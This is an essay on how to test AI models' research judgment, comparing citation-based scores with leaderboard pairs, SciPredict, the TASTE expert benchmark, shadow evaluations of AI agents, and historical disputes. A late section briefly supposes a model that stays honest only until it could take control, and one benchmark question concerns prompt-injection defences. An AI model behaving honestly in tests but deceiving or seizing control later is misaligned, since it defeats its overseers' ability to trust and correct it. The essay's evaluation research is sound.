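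Kitcher's argument is compatible with much of this, because when many researchers pursue the same approach, that is a reason to work on a less popular one but not to believe it is right. A developer might therefore want a model to share the field's estimates of what is true but not to divide its effort the way the field does. Citation counts and matching scores reflect both what people believed and what they chose to work on.

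The value of a model's agreement with the field also depends on how the model reached it. Suppose the field picks the better of two ideas 70 per cent of the time, and a model using its own evidence does equally well, with errors independent of the field's. They agree on 58 per cent of pairs, and when they agree they are right 84 per cent of the time (0.49/0.58). A model that merely predicts the field's choice agrees with it every time but is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Knowing a year early what the field will think may be useful, but it gives people no new reason to think the field is right.

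The imitator would score 100 per cent on a citation-based test and the independent model 58 per cent. Training on that score would push the independent model towards imitation and reduce its epistemic independence, meaning its capacity to reach and keep a well-founded view that differs from the field's. This would affect the 42 per cent of pairs where the model and the field disagree. Each is equally likely to be right in those pairs, so an experiment would be most informative there.

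## Other ways to settle whether a judgment was good

When a model's judgment differs from its field's, an experiment can sometimes show which is right. Test builders have used experimental results as answer keys. They have also used replications, expert preferences and grading by people who had already worked on the same question.

| Answer key | What it records | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
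| Benchmark results | Which method scored higher | Low where public results exist | Whether the benchmark matters |
| New experiments | What happened in the laboratory | Experts' time to write each question | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Replications | Whether a finding appears again | A new study for each finding | Importance, and errors that both studies share |
| Expert preference | Which proposal researchers favour | About an hour of their time per pair | Errors that the experts share |
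| Shadow evaluations | How authors grade an AI agent's attempt at their own question | Days of work and thousands of dollars | Whether the agent would have chosen a good question |

### Which idea scored higher

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* takes its answers from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. The researchers collected 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks and had a language model describe each method without its results. They then formed 11,488 pairs of methods tested on the same benchmark. The judge reads the benchmark's goal and both descriptions, then predicts which method scored higher. The higher-scoring method is the right answer even if nobody has cited it.

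As in the test by Tong and colleagues, a judge must be right about each pair in both orders of presentation. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 20 per cent before training and 77.1 per cent after training on thousands of pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without special training.

The trained model did much worse outside language tasks. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis, it scored 46 per cent, and the best of several trained versions scored 49 per cent. A judge that guessed once and kept that answer when the order changed would score 50 per cent, not 25. On the language pairs, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85 per cent of the time. If they were as consistent on these 705 pairs, the best version was right in at most 58 per cent of its consistent answers. It did better on another team's set of 1,750 pairs from several fields, scoring 67.5 per cent,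 well above the 50 per cent expected from consistent guessing.

Favoring fashionable ideas can still raise a judge's score on this test. When the gap in scores was widest, nearly all the trained versions did better if the newer idea had won. The phrase "more recent" began to appear in one version's justifications for its choices, although the descriptions gave no dates. Preferring the newer idea is sensible on leaderboards, where newer methods often win, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two new ideas.

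Benchmark scores also depend on how carefully each team tuned its method, as the comparisons of optimizers showed. Like a replication, a benchmark could fail to reveal the flaw in the invented paper A.

### Predicting experiments and replications

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, uses laboratory results instead of leaderboards. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. One question asks which protective chemical would leave the most marine worm larvae alive after freezing and thawing. The correct answer is that the chemicals tested individually all did equally well.

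The 15 models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. Two-fifths of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13 per cent, so the weakest models did little better than that.

The experts' assessments of their own answers were much more reliable than the models'. The experts' accuracy was about 5 per cent on results they thought were impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent on results they thought were feasible to predict. The models' accuracy was only about 20 per cent even when their stated confidence was very high and they rated the result as highly feasible to predict.

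This difference matters for research taste, because people usually learn more from an experiment when they can't already predict its result. A judge without this sense of its own limits could recommend experiments with obvious answers and skip the ones a laboratory needs to run. But all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have been trained on the papers, so a fair test of them would need new questions.

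In the SCORE programme, the median correlation between forecasts and replication results was 0.23. If predictions follow a bell curve and half of all findings replicate, a forecaster with that correlation who is shown one finding that replicates and one that doesn't would pick the one that replicates about 63 per cent of the time. That is better than the rough estimate of 52 per cent for choosing a paper with three times as many citations, but still far from reliable.

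Accuracy figures for predictions about single findings also need a baseline. The machine-learning models that Lee discusses were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time. If only 39 per cent of findings replicated, as in the source of the models' training data, a program that always predicted failure would be right 61 per cent of the time.

### Asking experienced researchers

Experiments and replications can show whether an idea is good only after somebody has tried it. For their benchmark *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues instead asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to assess untried proposals.

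The starting point was 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. One question asked why defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input do well on benchmarks but fail in real use. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

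Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. The schedule implies about 90 hours of rating and discussion, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the finished benchmark.

Before discussion, researchers agreed about which proposal was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 per cent, but for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent.

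Baig and colleagues measured agreement against researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so the improvement isn't just a result of partners persuading each other. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent agreement, which suggests that talking added information. Some of that information corrected mistakes, because about 17 per cent of disagreements arose when someone had misread a proposal.

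The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. That researcher's preference is the label, and other researchers' scores agreed with it 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues use this figure to estimate expert accuracy, but agreement can't show whether the preferred proposals were better. The 23 per cent disagreement rate is the same as in the NeurIPS experiment of 2021. By the same rough calculation, a judge that knew the researchers' shared view perfectly would match about 87 per cent of the labels.

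The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would also score about 60 per cent on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it reasoned for longer, which is somewhat better evidence of real skill. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Some models may have failed because they gave too much weight to the question. The researchers told them to judge the proposals on their own merits, but the models' explanations often focused on how well each proposal answered the question. When the researchers hid the question, five models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question.

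### How fashion can enter an expert key

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels in *TASTE*, so a model could do much better on it by learning that person's preferences. All ten researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. They were instructed to judge as mentors in Anthropic's programme would, and to give the top score only to ideas at a mentor's level.

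Baig and colleagues had a language model rate how closely each proposal resembled the mentors' own, and used this rating as a sign of quality when choosing the final set. They judged that this improved the proposals but made them less novel compared with the mentors' work. The selection therefore favoured familiar ideas, and an unfamiliar approach could be dropped before any researcher scored it.

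Filtering for confidence removes careless judgments, but it keeps any mistake that all the researchers make confidently. It may also remove the cases where independent judgment matters most. About 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21 per cent from different views on importance, tractability and novelty. In some of those cases, the minority may have been right.

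In the main test, Baig and colleagues told each model to predict a particular researcher's preference and set aside its own. When they asked for the models' own judgments instead, Claude Opus 5 improved from 51 to 62 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46 per cent. With only 92 pairs, chance could explain much of both changes.

The researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and harder to complete. A plan to check whether the classifier in paper A detects lies might look unoriginal and easy, so it might do badly on this test too.

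Carrying out some of the proposals would show whether the experts had chosen well. But testing ten preferred and ten rejected proposals, with two people working four months on each, would take more than 13 years of one person's work.

### Grading a whole research project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgment over an entire project. In their "shadow evaluations", an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the question.

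The team ran two such evaluations on papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a table-analysis model no longer resemble its earlier data. In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering with almost no help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. The authors nevertheless gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six signals it had designed, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

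AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

These failures of tactical taste would be hard to see in a test where a model only chooses between two abstracts. Shadow evaluations reveal less about strategic taste, because people choose the question. They can also reflect the graders' preferences. The graders co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might favour their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these risks and have released the materials for one paper so that others can judge it. Two projects are also too few to estimate how often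 an agent would succeed.

### Separating judgment from popularity

Citation records are so plentiful that it may be worth improving them as a test of judgment before abandoning them. One way is to build a simple predictor that uses only signs of popularity, such as the authors' past citations, recent growth in the topic and whether the paper introduces a dataset. Testers can then measure how well a judge does on the pairs of papers that this predictor gets wrong.

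Suppose the predictor picks the more cited paper in 70 of 100 pairs. Two judges, F and G, each get 75 right:

| Judge | Correct in the 70 pairs the predictor got right | Correct in the 30 pairs it got wrong | Ordinary accuracy | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the predictor | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Always opposes the predictor | 0 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| F | 68 | 7 | 75% | 60% |
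| G | 57 | 18 | 75% | 71% |

Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish F from G, but on the 30 difficult pairs, F is right 23 per cent of the time and G 60 per cent. G is evidently using information that the predictor lacks. Scoring only those pairs would give 100 per cent to a judge that always opposed the predictor. Averaging the success rates on the difficult pairs and the other pairs instead gives 50 per cent both to that judge and to one that always copies the predictor.

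The repair removes only the kinds of fashion that the predictor captures. G might have picked up on something the predictor misses, such as which abstracts sound confident. Some of the 30 pairs will also have gone against the predictor by luck, so even an excellent judge would miss many of them. The answer key still consists of citations, so a high score would show that a judge had learned more than crude popularity, but not that it could recognise ideas that work.

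### Disputes that the majority lost

Test builders could instead collect past disputes in which later evidence went against the majority. Two candidates are the bacterial theory of ulcers and the correction of Kaplan's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Repeating the majority view of the time would give the wrong answer in every case.

Such a test would need just as many disputes in which the majority was right. Otherwise, a judge could get a perfect score by always backing the dissenters. Rosenow's theory that infected teeth caused ulcers would be a useful case of this kind. The test's builders should rely on evidence that bears directly on the dispute, because a later change of opinion could be another fashion.

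Suppose a judge reviews 20 disputes where the dissenters were right and 20 where they were wrong, and backs the dissenters in 12 of the first group and 4 of the second. It backs dissenters three times as often when they are right, and in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a judge needed a ratio of about 2.5 to do better than always following the field. But with so few cases, the judge's true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 7.7.

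Collecting more cases would be difficult, and the famous ones are probably in models' training data. A tester could disguise names and dates, but a model trained on medical history would still identify the case from the mention of a stomach bacterium. Recent disputes avoid this problem if the evidence appeared after the model's training cutoff, though few will have been settled so soon.

### Longer horizons and older knowledge

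Waiting ten years would allow many novel papers to overcome their early disadvantage in citations. But a model released in December 2026 would not be scored until December 2036, probably long after its developer had replaced it. The score could still help people evaluate the training method if newer models used the same one. Developers could cheaply keep this option open by storing their models' predictions now.

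A model trained only on old text could be tested without a wait, because we already know what happened after its training data ends. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Clymer's proposal to exclude everything after 2020 from training follows the same principle.

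Hassabis's test concerns discovery, but testers could also use such a model to study judgment. They could describe several research programmes from 1911, ask which deserved more work, and check how each had turned out 5, 20 and 100 years later. They could also train models with different cutoffs to see when the evidence became strong enough for a good judge to change their mind. For example, a model with a 1954 cutoff should perhaps be less confident that bacteria cause ulcers than one with a 1984 cutoff.

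A shortage of text would limit the model's capability. If a team collected 100 billion tokens from before 1911, it would have enough to train a model with about 5 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is far smaller than the systems whose judgment developers most want to test. A cutoff of 2020 would leave much more text, but only about six years of later outcomes.

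Later knowledge could also leak in. A scanned book may carry the date of its first edition but include a modern introduction. Developers usually use recent examples to teach a model to answer questions, and these could reveal what happened next. Even the tester's choice of question can give a hint, since someone who asks a 1911 model about gravity and acceleration already knows where physics was heading.

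A good result would show that a training method can produce sound judgment about early twentieth-century physics. Developers would still need evidence that the method works for AI safety, where the questions and the quality of the evidence are very different.

### Questions that no experiment has settled

Researchers can't safely test whether a model that has always been honest would stay honest once it could take control, so they have to argue from weaker evidence. A benchmark can test honesty in particular situations, and a replication can check a result that the argument relies on. Questions like those in *SciPredict* about feasibility could test whether a judge knows which parts of the problem an experiment could answer. None of these methods shows how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour once it could take control.

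Historical disputes can offer some practice at this kind of reasoning. Physicists, for example, had to argue about relativity before they had much evidence. But somebody found a way to settle every dispute whose answer we now know, so success on those cases may not carry over to questions that stay open. Expert preferences and shadow evaluations can cover open questions immediately, though the experts may all share the same mistaken assumption. Testers could apply the popularity check here too, by looking at pairs where experts preferred the less fashionable proposal.

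In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in areas such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Raters score how central each critique's target is to the position, how strongly the critique damages that target, and whether the critique is correct and clear.

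One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a report of someone's belief is still a factual statement. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique pointing out that the second premise hides a moral claim. People can agree on these ratings without agreeing on whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

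Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques to see how far such agreement extends, and two others rated some of them. The experts then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, they largely agreed about the strength of the argument even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

GPT-5 was the best model at ranking critiques, with slightly less than half the error of random guessing. But the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong, while AI-written ones were more often weak, so a model could do well partly by recognising style. One researcher also rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues have since combined three benchmarks for reasoning without practical feedback from experiments in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026).

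A model could rate every argument well and still choose an unimportant question. A laboratory could still ask it for the strongest objection to a popular research direction and have researchers who favour that direction rate the objection. If they found it strong, they would have a reason to reconsider that didn't depend on the direction's popularity.
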